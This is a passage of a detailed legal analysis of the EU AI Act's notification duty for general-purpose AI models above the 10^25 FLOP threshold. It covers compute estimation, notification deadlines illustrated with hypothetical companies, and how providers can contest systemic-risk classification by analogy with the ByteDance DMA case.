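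However, the Commission also expects a provider to notify if it can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. If the true total is equally likely to be anywhere within the margin, the chance that the model is above the threshold is about 8% at an estimate of 8 × 10^24, 31% at 9 × 10^24 and 47% at 9.8 × 10^24. The Commission does not say what probability counts as reasonably likely, but a provider at 9.8 × 10^24 would find it hard to argue that it could not foresee crossing the threshold.

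The margin allows for error in the estimate but does not raise the threshold. Article 51(2) depends on the computation actually used, and the Guidelines give no assurance that an honest underestimate will protect a provider. If a company forecasts 9 × 10^24 FLOP and its records later show 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the presumption applies to its model.

Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so the choice of method alone can put an estimate outside the allowed margin of error. If a provider reports the lower figure and the higher one is correct, the true total is about 40% above its estimate, which is outside the margin. If it reports the higher figure and the lower one is correct, the true total is about 29% below its estimate, which is just inside. A provider with both figures and no reason to trust one more than the other would do better to report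 the higher one or investigate the difference.

The Commission expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. For a hardware estimate, useful records would include the type and number of chips in each period, the hours, the number format and how the provider measured utilisation. For an architecture estimate, they would include the active parameters, the tokens processed, including repeats, and the lengths of the training sequences. A provider near the threshold should also record what it left out and why, since a single exclusion can determine whether the total reaches it. Once training has finished, the provider should be able to use these records to calculate a much more accurate figure than the forecast.

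### Estimating a model from outside

Researchers, including those at Epoch AI, have to use the same arithmetic with less information to work out whether a model with undisclosed training compute is above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission did this for the eight models in its annex. For two, it took the GPU hours from the developer's published description and assumed the utilisation, and for the other six it used the numbers of parameters and tokens.

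If a developer publishes the number of parameters and tokens, as in the Llama example, the estimate of pre-training compute can be fairly good, but it may miss later training. Heim and Koessler found in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added around 1% to pre-training compute, and up to about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. Adding 14% to a pre-training total of 9 × 10^24 would give about 1.03 × 10^25, above the threshold. In the Joint Research Centre study's estimate for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, about 20% of the computation came after pre-training, which suggests that the missed amount can be even larger.

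If the developer publishes neither figure, the uncertainties multiply. Suppose reports suggest that a company used between 5,000 and 10,000 H100s for between 60 and 100 days, and an outsider assumes a utilisation between 30% and 50%. The lowest values give 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the highest give 4.3 × 10^25, more than five times as much, so the model could be above or below the threshold.

An outsider without information about chips or data can try to estimate a model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose training compute is known. This is weaker evidence. Heim and Koessler report that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so two models with similar scores could have used very different amounts of computation. The estimate can identify a model that is probably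 far above the threshold, but it can't settle a case close to it.

Heim and Koessler also suggest that compute providers, such as cloud companies that rent out chips, could verify how much computation a developer used without revealing its trade secrets. A cloud company would know the number and type of chips and how many hours they ran, which are three of the four inputs to the hardware formula. It might not know the utilisation, or which hours the developer spent on failed experiments and evaluations that don't count towards the total. Its records could show that a developer's chips could not have performed 10^25 operations in the time available, but they could not alone prove that a model had passed the threshold.

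## Notifying the Commission: when, how and with what information

Article 52(1), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, requires a provider to notify the Commission of a model with high-impact capabilities "without delay" and within two weeks at most. The two weeks start when the model meets the capability requirement or when "it becomes known that it will be met". A company that has its figures ready on the first day but waits until the fourteenth therefore arguably breaks the rule, even though it meets the two-week deadline.

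The notification period has to start when the model passes 10^25 FLOP or when the provider learns that it will, whichever comes first. If a provider could wait until the model passed the threshold, the Act's reference to advance knowledge would have no effect. For models this large, the provider nearly always knows in advance, because it has to reserve the chips before it can start training.

### Why the duty begins before training ends

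Recital 112 also notes that developers allocate computing resources in advance, so a provider can tell before training is complete whether its model will pass the threshold. Early notice lets the AI Office prepare for the release and lets the provider start talking to the Office. According to the recital, this is especially important for models that a company plans to release as open source, because the necessary measures may be harder to apply after release. The company can't recall weights that other people have already downloaded.

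In its Guidelines, the European Commission asks providers to estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run. A provider whose estimate meets the threshold then has two weeks to notify the Commission, so a company that finishes its estimate the day before training starts could notify almost two weeks into the run.

Under the Guidelines, providers should notify the Commission once a model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold, but Article 52(1) refers to knowledge that it will, which is harder to establish. A provider whose forecast gave a 60% chance of passing 10^25 could argue that it did not yet know, but this is rarely worth doing because the basic notification is short.

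Notifying early also doesn't make the other systemic-risk duties apply sooner. In its FAQ on the AI Act help site, the European Commission says that these duties apply once the model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a). But the Guidelines call for risk assessment throughout a model's lifecycle, which starts with the large pre-training run. The Commission does not explain which date applies to a model that is only partway to the threshold. The cautious course is to start assessing risks, and protecting the weights from theft, when the pre-training run starts.

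### Two timelines

Two hypothetical companies, Hazel and Larch, are training general-purpose models in 2027 and plan to release them in the EU. Hazel sets aside 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the start. Larch initially plans to use 7 × 10^24 FLOP but changes its plan in the fourth month.

| Company | Date | Event | Two-week period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel | 1 March | Allocates 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Begins, and ends on 15 March |
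| Hazel | 1 April | Starts pre-training | Already over |
| Hazel | 31 May | Passes 10^25 FLOP | No new period |
| Larch | 1 April | Starts pre-training, forecasting 7 × 10^24 FLOP | None |
| Larch | 12 July | Extends post-training, forecasting 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Begins, and ends on 26 July |
| Larch | Mid-September | Passes 10^25 FLOP | No new period |

Hazel plans 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training over 90 days and 3 × 10^24 FLOP of other work that counts towards the threshold. Even if its estimate were 30% too high, the total would be about 1.3 × 10^25, so it knows on 1 March that the model will pass the threshold. It must notify the Commission before training begins, about eleven weeks before the model reaches 10^25 FLOP.

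Hazel might allocate the chips on 1 March but not work out the FLOP total until 30 March. It should count the two weeks from 1 March, because a company that has reserved enough chips for 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP can reasonably foresee that it will pass the threshold. The Guidelines could be read as starting the two weeks on 30 March, since the Commission tells providers to notify "following this estimation", but a company shouldn't be able to extend its deadline by putting off the calculation.

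Larch has no duty to notify in April. Its forecast is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and even 30% more would be only 9.1 × 10^24. By July it has used about 6 × 10^24. Its researchers then find that longer reinforcement learning improves the model, and management approves another 4 × 10^24 FLOP. From that day Larch knows the total will reach 1.1 × 10^25, although the model won't pass 10^25 FLOP until mid-September at the current pace. If Larch waited until then and took two more weeks to notify the Commission, its notification would be nearly ten weeks late.

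The Act doesn't settle whose knowledge counts. Suppose Larch's researchers asked for the extra computation on 28 June and management approved it on 12 July. If the request was competing with several others for the same chips, it was only a proposal, and the two weeks are better counted from the approval. If approval was a formality, the Commission could say that Larch could reasonably foresee in June that the model would reach the threshold, and the two weeks would have ended on the day management approved the request. A company near the threshold can avoid this problem by recalculating the model's total computation whenever someone asks for a large amount of extra training.

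Larch would have the same duty if it had already released the model, because training after release still counts toward the total. One notification should cover every version that Larch develops from the same pre-training run, even if it sells them under different names.

A provider may also use less compute than it planned. If Hazel notified in March and then abandoned the run at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, its model would never meet the compute requirement. The Guidelines describe no procedure for withdrawing a notification, so Hazel would have to write to the AI Office and explain that it had stopped the run.

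### What the notification contains

Article 52(1) asks for the information needed to demonstrate that the model has met the requirement. In the Guidelines, the Commission interprets this as two items in particular:

- the estimated amount of computation that triggered the duty, in FLOP and to two significant figures
- a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations it made where it lacked precise information.

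Two significant figures are enough for an estimate that may be wrong by up to 30%, but rounding can mislead close to the threshold. An estimate of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP rounds to 1.0 × 10^25, which looks like exactly the threshold, and Article 51(2) covers only models above it. A provider should compare the unrounded estimate with 10^25 and round only in the notification.

Hazel's notification could be short. It would report 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, of which 1.5 × 10^25 comes from the architecture formula, with 125 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. The other 3 × 10^24 would come from a budget of about 1.7 million H100 hours for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, assuming 50% of peak speed. Hazel would add that the 50% was measured in an earlier run and that the planned chip hours may change.

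A company that has to notify because it modified someone else's model reports the computation that triggered the duty. Cedar, the hypothetical modifier that spent 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP on Birch's model, would report that figure. It would presumably also have to give the original model's 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or explain why it couldn't find that figure, because otherwise nobody can tell whether Cedar used more than a third of the original computation.

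The Commission's list does not include a release date, safety test results or benchmark scores. Benchmark scores become relevant if the provider disputes the classification, since it may send its arguments with the notification. The words "in particular" also allow the AI Office to ask for more information.

### Where to send it, and what the Code of Practice adds

Providers must send notifications through EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page that accompanies the Guidelines. This document submission platform protects confidentiality and confirms authenticity. The Commission offers technical guidance on using it. The page cites Articles 51(2) and 52(2) as the basis for notifications, but the duty is in Article 52(1). An earlier copy of the page, SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, hosted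 by Sorbonne University, gave an e-mail address instead and mentioned "practical guidance for the notification" from the AI Office.

The instruction to use EU SEND comes from the Commission, as Article 52 doesn't prescribe a channel, but a provider would gain nothing by using another one. It should arrange access before it has a figure to report, because the two-week notification period may already have started by then. Authorised representatives can also submit documents. However, a developer from outside the EU only has to appoint one before placing its model on the market, which may be months after the notification is due, so it may have to notify the Commission itself.

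The Commission does not appear to have published a notification form, but it has published a template for the related duty to report serious incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes this template, which is dated 4 November 2025 and has set fields for providers to complete.

Signing the Code of Practice doesn't replace notification, because the Code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, while the duty to notify is in Article 52. Signatories must also submit two other documents through EU SEND. The Safety and Security Framework (Measure 1.4 of the Code's safety and security chapter) describes how the company assesses and manages systemic risks, and the Model Report (Measure 7.7) covers a particular model.

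A provider that hasn't signed the Code of Practice must report how it intends to comply. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's own measures with those in the Code. It warns in the Guidelines that such providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they are doing to comply.

The Commission also gave providers less leeway on notification than on the Code's commitments. It accepted that some would need time after August 2025 for the more complex duties, but it called notification "straightforward" and expected providers to notify it "without any further delay".

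### Models in training on 2 August 2025

When Chapter V began to apply on 2 August 2025, some developers had known for months that their models would pass 10^25 FLOP. The Commission therefore counted the two-week notification period from that date. It expected providers to notify by 16 August 2025 if they had already trained, were training or planned to train a model with systemic risk and intended to release it after 2 August.

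The Commission also asked providers that expected difficulty meeting their duties to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply. It promised particular consideration for companies that had not released a model with systemic risk before. This help concerned compliance in general, and the Guidelines do not extend the 16 August deadline.

On a plain reading, the August 2027 deadline for models released before 2 August 2025 also covers notification, so two models trained at the same time can have different notification deadlines. If two companies each finished a 2 × 10^25 FLOP run in May 2025, the one that released its model in July 2025 would have until August 2027 to notify, while the one that released in September would have had to notify by 16 August 2025.

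The Commission's broad definition of a model extends the later deadline to some new products. The Commission accepts in its frequently asked questions that the transitional period may still apply to a release "happening now" if the provider built it from a model already on the market before August 2025. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a release qualifies, because that may depend on unpublished details of how the provider trained it.

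### Highly capable models below the threshold

Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the Commission when its model has high-impact capabilities, the condition in Article 51(1)(a). That condition doesn't mention computation. On that wording, Birch has to notify because its model matches the leading ones, even though it was trained with only 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission reads the duty more narrowly, and its publications aren't fully consistent.

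| Text | What triggers the duty to notify | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 52(1) | High-impact capabilities, or knowledge that the model will have them | Yes |
| Recital 112 | Requirements that lead to the presumption | No, but courts use it to interpret the article |
| Guidelines | The 10^25 threshold, or a large enough modification of a model with high-impact capabilities | No |
| Frequently asked questions | The 10^25 threshold, with no notification expected below it unless the Commission has designated the model | No |
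| Summary of Article 52 on the help site | The compute threshold or high-impact capabilities | No |

The last row comes from the European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives a short summary before the legal text. Of the three Commission texts, only this one follows the article's wording. The Commission notes there that its summaries are not legally binding.

The narrower reading has practical advantages. A two-week period needs a starting date, and a provider can identify the day its forecast passed 10^25 FLOP much more easily than the day its model caught up with the leading ones. The provider must also demonstrate that it has met the requirement, which is difficult when no official benchmark exists. Recital 112 also supports the Commission's reading, because it ties notification to requirements "that lead to the presumption".

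A recital can't narrow an article. Recital 112 also describes early notice as "especially relevant" to the compute threshold, which suggests that the drafters expected other triggers. The Commission's position is therefore more convincing as an enforcement policy than as an interpretation of Article 52(1).

The Commission's policy matters more to Birch at present, because the Commission enforces the duty and has said publicly that it does not expect providers below 10^25 FLOP to notify. Its frequently asked questions say that it doesn't expect them to comply with the safety and security obligations either, unless it has designated their model. This is more lenient than the Guidelines, under which a provider must comply as soon as its model has high-impact capabilities. If the Commission tried to fine Birch for not notifying, Birch could cite the Commission's own advice.

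The advice doesn't bind the Court of Justice, and the Commission can revise it. Article 89(2) also lets companies that build products on Birch's model complain to the AI Office about an infringement. Birch should therefore keep a record of why it didn't notify. It should also track its computation, because another 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training would bring the model to the threshold.

Birch could notify voluntarily, using benchmark results instead of a compute figure. Few companies would want to, because a company that does so concedes that its model belongs in the systemic-risk tier. Birch would then have little basis for resisting the Article 55 duties or, if it had published the weights, for keeping the open-source exemptions. It could instead ask for the Commission's view, without making that concession, by talking informally with the AI Office, which encourages contact during training.

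Cedar's modified version of Birch's model has a total of 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the Commission expects a notification under the Guidelines but not under its frequently asked questions. The Guidelines are safer to follow because they deal with modifiers specifically and the Commission has committed to basing its enforcement on them.

### What is public about notifications

The Commission has not published the number of notifications it has received or named the models or providers concerned. Its closest statement is in a help-site answer on its enforcement powers, where it reports that the AI Office has "received information" from providers since August 2025 and that most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code. That information may include notifications, but the Commission doesn't say so. Its earlier count of a "handful of companies" was of developers, not notifications,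 and dates from before the duty to notify applied.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. It sets no date for the first list, and none appears to be public. Confidentiality is a good reason to leave out compute figures and unreleased models, but a weaker reason for having no list, because the names of models already on sale are not secret.

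Two press reports on the Commission's talks with Anthropic don't mention a notification. In April 2026 the Commission confirmed that it was discussing Anthropic's models with the company, including cybersecurity models not yet available in the EU. According to Income Magazine's *CE*, a Romanian version of a Reuters report, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed to Anthropic's commitment to the Code, which he said included an obligation to assess and reduce risks from a service that the company might or might not offer in Europe. CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic* reported that by June the two sides had held several productive meetings about EU bodies' access to Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding flaws in software.

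That silence is weak evidence about whether Anthropic notified the Commission, or had to. According to the Commission's questions and answers on the Guidelines, providers notify the AI Office about models "to be placed on the EU market", a phrase it uses for the duties that began in August 2025. In its help-site answer on enforcement, the Commission states more broadly that providers must notify when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. A company that had not decided on a European release would have to notify under the second description but perhaps not under the first.

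The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about the safety and security of models. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. These companies don't necessarily have models with systemic risk, because every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary.

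Researchers can estimate which released models used more than 10^25 FLOP, but they can't infer the number of notifications from that. Several releases may count as one model, providers of some models have until 2027 to comply, and some notified models may never reach the market.

The lack of a public list also affects companies that modify models. If Cedar wants to fine-tune a model but can't find out or estimate its training compute, Cedar's substitute limit depends on whether the original model has systemic risk. Cedar may have to ask the original developer whether it does.

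## Contesting the classification

A provider can dispute the classification when it notifies the Commission. Under Article 52(2), it may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, although it meets the capability condition, exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject the arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has not demonstrated its claim. The model then remains classified as having systemic risk.

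A provider that succeeds escapes the duties in Article 55 and can use the open-source exemptions if its model meets their conditions.

### Two kinds of argument

In its Guidelines, the European Commission accepts that a provider can contest the classification in two ways. It can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, so the presumption is wrong in its case. It can also accept that the model is among the most advanced but argue that it presents no systemic risk.

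An argument that a model lacks high-impact capabilities needs an extra legal step, because Article 52(2) mentions only the absence of systemic risk. The Commission relies on Article 3(65), which defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities, and concludes that a model without those capabilities cannot present such risks. Without this reading, the provider of a weak model might be unable to contest the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities, because Article 52(2) literally addresses only providers whose models do have them.

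A provider will find it harder to argue that its model is harmless, because it has to rule out every risk that fits the definition of systemic risk. For example, showing that the model is weak in biology would not help if it can write effective malware.

Safeguards don't help a provider argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced models or that it is harmless. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be capable of doing so, so its refusals don't show whether it matches the most advanced models. The Commission also rejects safeguards as evidence that a model is harmless because the underlying risk remains, but the provider can count them towards its duty to mitigate risks under Article 55.

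It is sometimes hard to tell a safeguard from a characteristic of the model. Suppose a provider removes all virology papers from its training data so that the model never learns the subject. The Commission lists data curation among the facts that bear on a model's capabilities, which suggests that the provider may rely on the filtering. But the filtering is also a mitigation, because the provider did it to reduce a risk. The better view is that filtering counts in a low-capability argument if it leaves the model well behind the most advanced models overall. A gap in one subject would not do that, and a customer might fill it with a little further training.

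### The burden and the standard of proof

The provider bears the burden of proof. If it argues that its model's capabilities are low, the Commission will assess whether its arguments are sufficiently substantiated and "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Article 52 does not use the word "manifestly", which comes from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", the companies behind the largest online platforms.

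The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes numerical thresholds, such as 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 3(5), which is worded almost the same as Article 52(2) of the AI Act, lets the company argue that, exceptionally, it is not one. The sentence on the burden of proof in the Commission's Guidelines also repeats Recital 23 of the DMA nearly word for word.

The leading case concerns ByteDance, which owns TikTok. ByteDance accepted that it passed the thresholds (TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022) but argued that it was not a gatekeeper. The Commission rejected its arguments in September 2023. The General Court (2024), the lower of the EU's two main courts, upheld that decision on 17 July 2024 in case T-1077/23.

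The court held that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that its arguments call the presumption into question. Raising doubts or offering prima facie evidence (evidence that is sufficient unless rebutted) is not enough, but the company does not have to disprove the presumption conclusively. The court also held that the Commission cannot dismiss evidence merely because it contains no figures, as long as it relates directly to the presumption. It added that the list of relevant factors in the DMA's recital could not be exhaustive, because one of the presumptions would then be impossible to rebut in practice.

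These points would help an AI provider, which could rely on an explanation of why its training data was poor as well as on test scores, and could object if the Commission treated a high FLOP count as conclusive. But winning such points may not be enough to win the case. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a legal blog post on ByteDance's later appeal, the General Court found that the Commission had been wrong to call ByteDance's low EU turnover irrelevant, but ByteDance still lost because it had not shown that its turnover and other evidence outweighed the presumption.

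ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. At a hearing on 12 May 2026, it argued that it only had to "call into question" its gatekeeper status, not prove it wrong (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). On 15 October, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the court, recommended dismissing the appeal. According to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*, the judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases and were expected to rule in the following months.

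Schrepel (2026) quotes Biondi's version of the standard in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, a commentary on the opinion. Under that version, arguments for rebutting the presumption must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses."

The comparison with the AI Act has limits, because the two laws attach different consequences to the same standard.

| | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
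|---|---|---|
| Basis of the presumption | Turnover or market value, number of users, and years above the user thresholds | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP |
| Where "manifestly" appears | In the law | Only in the non-binding Guidelines |
| Effect of meeting the standard | The Commission can open a market investigation | The Commission accepts the arguments |
| Time limit for the Commission's first decision | 45 working days | None |

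Under the Digital Markets Act, a company that manifestly calls the presumption into question usually gets a fuller investigation, in which it can try to prove its case. The AI Act has no such stage, so if the Commission applies its Guidelines literally, a provider can leave the systemic-risk tier by casting strong enough doubt on the presumption, without proving that its model lacks high-impact capabilities.

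Article 52 seems to ask for more than the Guidelines do, since the provider's arguments must "demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risk. At the hearing, ByteDance treated the matching phrase in the DMA as a stricter test than "manifestly call into question", but the Commission and the General Court see only one standard. If ByteDance were right, the AI Act would contain only the stricter test, and the Guidelines would be more lenient than the law. A provider should therefore prepare enough evidence to prove its claim. This applies even more if it argues that its model is harmless, because the Commission mentions no standard for that argument other than the wording of Article 52(2).

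### The evidence

The Commission expects a provider arguing that its model has low capabilities to include whatever it knows, at the time of notification, about the model's achieved or anticipated capabilities. This includes benchmark results or, if the model does not exist yet, forecasts of them. The Commission also "strongly" advises providers to submit other information that may affect capability, which it lists without explanation.

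| Information | How it could support a low-capability argument |
|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | A small network can store less knowledge, however long the developer trains it |
| Number of training examples | Much of the computation may have gone into repeating a limited set of data |
| Data curation and training techniques | Poor data or an outdated method yields less ability per FLOP |
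| Input and output types | A model that only generates video cannot write software or answer questions |
| Expected tool use | A model that cannot run code or search the web can complete fewer tasks |
| Expected context length (how much text the model can process at once) | A short limit rules out long documents and long pieces of work |

The row on input and output types could matter for some very large models. A video generator trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP may count as a general-purpose model, and it exceeds the threshold. But Article 3(64) compares it with the most advanced general-purpose models of every kind, most of which can reason and write code. Its provider would have a good argument that it is less capable than those models, even if no other company made better videos. The Commission might reply that it matches them at producing convincing fakes, and the Guidelines do not address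 whether being best at one thing is enough for classification.

Before training a model, a provider can forecast its benchmark scores with a scaling analysis. The provider trains small versions of the model with increasing amounts of computation, measures how their scores rise, and extends the trend to the planned size.

### The same argument at two sizes

Suppose a company, Rowan, plans to train a general-purpose model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It has trained two small versions, which scored 22% on a difficult test at 10^23 FLOP and 30% at 10^24, a gain of 8 points per tenfold increase in compute. Another company, Spruce, gets the same results from its small versions but plans to use 2 × 10^26 FLOP for its full model. The leading models, trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, score 85% on the test.

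Rowan's 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is 12 times the computation of the larger of the two small versions, so its forecast is 30 + 8 × log10(12), or about 39%. Spruce's forecast is 30 + 8 × log10(200), or about 48%.

| | Rowan | Spruce |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Multiple of the threshold | 1.2 | 20 |
| Forecast score | 39% | 48% |
| Forecast score with strong post-training | 49% | 59% |
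| Share of the leaders' training compute | 2.4% | 40% |

The fourth row includes improvements made after pre-training, using the top of Heim and Koessler's range, which is equivalent to 20 times the training compute. Both models are still far behind the leaders, so the two companies have nearly the same case on test scores alone.

The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, much as the DMA's recital provides for considering how far a platform's user numbers exceed the thresholds. This hardly counts against Rowan, whose model used about a fortieth of the leaders' computation. At the fourfold annual growth that Heim and Koessler reported, the leading companies would have been training models of that size more than two and a half years earlier. With forecasts this low and a clear account of its method, Rowan should have a good chance of success.

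Rowan should also recheck its arithmetic before contesting the classification, because its estimate is close to the threshold. If a more careful estimate came out below 10^25 FLOP, Rowan would have nothing to contest.

Spruce has a much weaker case. At the same growth rate, its model is only about eight months behind the leaders in training compute. Its forecast also extends the trend to 200 times the size of its largest test run, compared with 12 times for Rowan. To match the leaders' 85%, Rowan would have to gain about 51 points for each tenfold increase in compute, more than six times the trend it measured. Spruce would need only 24 points, three times its measured trend. The Commission would also ask why a company would pay for such a large run if it expected the model to perform so poorly.

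Spruce would need a believable reason for its low forecast, such as the model being restricted to video. Otherwise, it would need results from the finished model, which would come too late for the notification.

### When the evidence arrives too late

A provider must present its arguments "with its notification", so it has at most two weeks to prepare them once the notification period starts. A company should prepare a scaling analysis before it commits chips to the training run. It can also talk to the AI Office before notifying. ByteDance held four meetings with the Commission before it notified under the Digital Markets Act, according to Wolters Kluwer.

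Suppose Spruce expects a leading model, so it notifies the Commission without contesting the classification, but the finished model scores only 45%. That score is better evidence than any forecast, but the Commission has described no procedure for submitting it. The right to request reassessment in Article 52(5) covers only models the Commission has designated under Article 52(4).

The DMA opinion suggests that the words "with its notification" probably do not allow later evidence. Schrepel reports that Biondi read the DMA as requiring companies to submit all their rebuttal material with the notification. But the DMA's thresholds measure past turnover and users, so a company has most of its evidence when it notifies. An AI provider may have to notify before its model exists, which is a good reason to read the same words less strictly in the AI Act. Spruce should send the AI Office its results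 and ask the Commission to consider them, although the Commission might refuse.

### From notification to decision

Once a provider has submitted its arguments, the Commission decides whether to accept or reject them. Before rejecting them, it must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. The provider can also see the Commission's file, apart from other companies' business secrets and confidential material. The final decision must give reasons. The Commission bases these steps on Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees good administration, because Article 52 itself sets out almost no procedure.

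In 2026, the Commission adopted detailed rules for model evaluations and fines under the AI Act. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires providers facing a fine to respond to preliminary findings succinctly, in writing and within a period the Commission sets. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the rules don't cover disputes about classification, and they therefore set no period for responding to a draft rejection. ByteDance replied to the Commission's preliminary views within a week, on 2 August 2023, so a provider may not have much longer.

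Contesting the classification does not suspend any duties. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the systemic-risk duties have applied since the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a). If the Commission accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider. Suppose a provider releases its model in September and learns in December that the Commission has accepted its arguments. In the Commission's view, the provider must evaluate the model, report serious incidents and meet the other duties in Article 55 from September to December.

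This is hard to reconcile with the reason for accepting a low-capability argument. If Rowan's model never matched the leaders, it never met the condition that triggers the duties and was only presumed to have met it. A company that the Commission fined for neglecting the duties during those months could argue this in court. Complying would still be safer, since the company cannot know in advance that it will win.

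An acceptance can also be temporary. The provider must notify the Commission again if it learns that the facts behind the decision have changed substantially, or that the information it gave was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision. For example, Rowan would have to notify again if further reinforcement learning would raise its model's score from 39% to 75%. The Commission can also designate a model after accepting the provider's arguments, for instance because the model has gained a very large number of business users.

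### Review by the EU courts

A provider can ask the General Court to annul a rejection under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the same route ByteDance took. It has two months from receiving the decision to file, plus ten days for distance. It can argue that the Commission misread the law, made a serious error about the facts or breached its procedural rights. The EU courts generally give the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions, but they check that its evidence is accurate and supports its conclusions. If the provider wins, the court annuls the decision and the Commission must reconsider the case.

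The provider could also challenge the Guidelines' reading of the Act, including the "manifestly" standard, because the Guidelines do not bind the court. But it probably couldn't use new evidence about its model. According to Wolters Kluwer, the General Court held that a company cannot present arguments or evidence against the DMA's presumptions for the first time in court. If the judges apply the same rule to the AI Act, a provider could lose because it left arguments or evidence out of its notification.

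Procedural errors lead to annulment only if they could have changed the result. The Commission had not told ByteDance that it disagreed with the company's argument that it had no "ecosystem" of connected services. The General Court let the decision stand because the Commission's other reasons were enough to support it.

Court proceedings also take a long time compared with the life of an AI model. The General Court expedited ByteDance's case and still took eight months from the request to the judgment. The appeal was undecided more than two years later. A lawsuit does not suspend the Commission's decision, and the General Court refused ByteDance's request for interim measures in February 2024. An AI provider would probably have to meet the systemic-risk duties during the case, and might have replaced its model before the court ruled. A lawsuit would be worthwhile mainly to settle a legal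 question that affects several of the provider's models.

A competitor of Rowan could also try to challenge an acceptance in court, but it would have to learn of the decision and show that it was directly and individually affected. Opera, which makes a web browser, has brought a similar challenge to the Commission's decision not to treat Microsoft's Edge browser as a gatekeeper service.

### Is the route too narrow or too uncertain?

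The law firm DLA Piper criticises the criteria for rebutting the presumption as qualitative and says they give the Commission wide discretion to decide whether a model matches the most advanced ones. It adds that a provider may struggle to show that various abilities have not emerged in its model and will not emerge later.

Emerging abilities are a serious problem for an argument that a model is harmless, because one dangerous ability could defeat it. They are less of a problem for an argument that the model has low capability, because Rowan has to show that its model is well behind the leaders, not that it lacks every dangerous ability. The General Court did not require conclusive proof from ByteDance, and the duty to notify again covers abilities that appear later.

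The uncertainty about what counts as "most advanced" is harder to resolve. Rowan can show that it scores 39% against the leaders' 85%, but without an official cut-off it cannot know whether 60% would have been too high. The case law does not help much. Schrepel searched a collection of 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ByteDance judgment, which is under appeal. He also objects that the DMA reverses the ordinary rule in competition law that the authority must prove its case.

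The burden of proof reasonably falls on the provider, because it knows its data, methods and test results, while the Commission would have to request them. A provider whose challenge fails can still sell its model. A strict standard prevents companies from delaying their duties with weak arguments, and the Commission's refusal to suspend the duties during a challenge removes most of the remaining incentive to bring such challenges.

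The word "exceptionally" in Article 52(2) becomes a problem as more ordinary models pass 10^25 FLOP. When only a few companies trained models that large, a model above the threshold that lagged well behind the leaders was an exception. If tens of models pass it, as Bertuzzi expected in 2026, many will be in Rowan's position. The Commission should not reject a sound low-capability argument because many other providers can make the same one, since the test in Article 3(64) is whether each model matches the leaders. But contesting the classification model by model would be a slow way to correct an outdated threshold.

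Criticism of the route for contesting the classification began before the duties took effect. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a higher or otherwise revised threshold and a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52(2) already provides such a mechanism, so they may have wanted a clearer or easier procedure.

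Experience under the DMA suggests that such a route can work. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its web browser without a further investigation. Every service that went through a market investigation after its owner disputed the presumption also avoided designation, including Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing and Edge. The AI Act, however, has no investigation stage in which a provider could strengthen a promising but incomplete case.

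No provider appears to have publicly contested a model's classification under Article 52(2), and no court case about it is public. The Commission has not published any decision accepting or rejecting such a challenge. Outsiders would find successful challenges especially hard to detect, because the models concerned would not appear on the public list of models with systemic risk, even once the Commission publishes one. The Commission could make the standard more predictable by publishing redacted summaries of its decisions, including the test results and comparison models it considered.

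## Designation by the Commission, including models below the threshold

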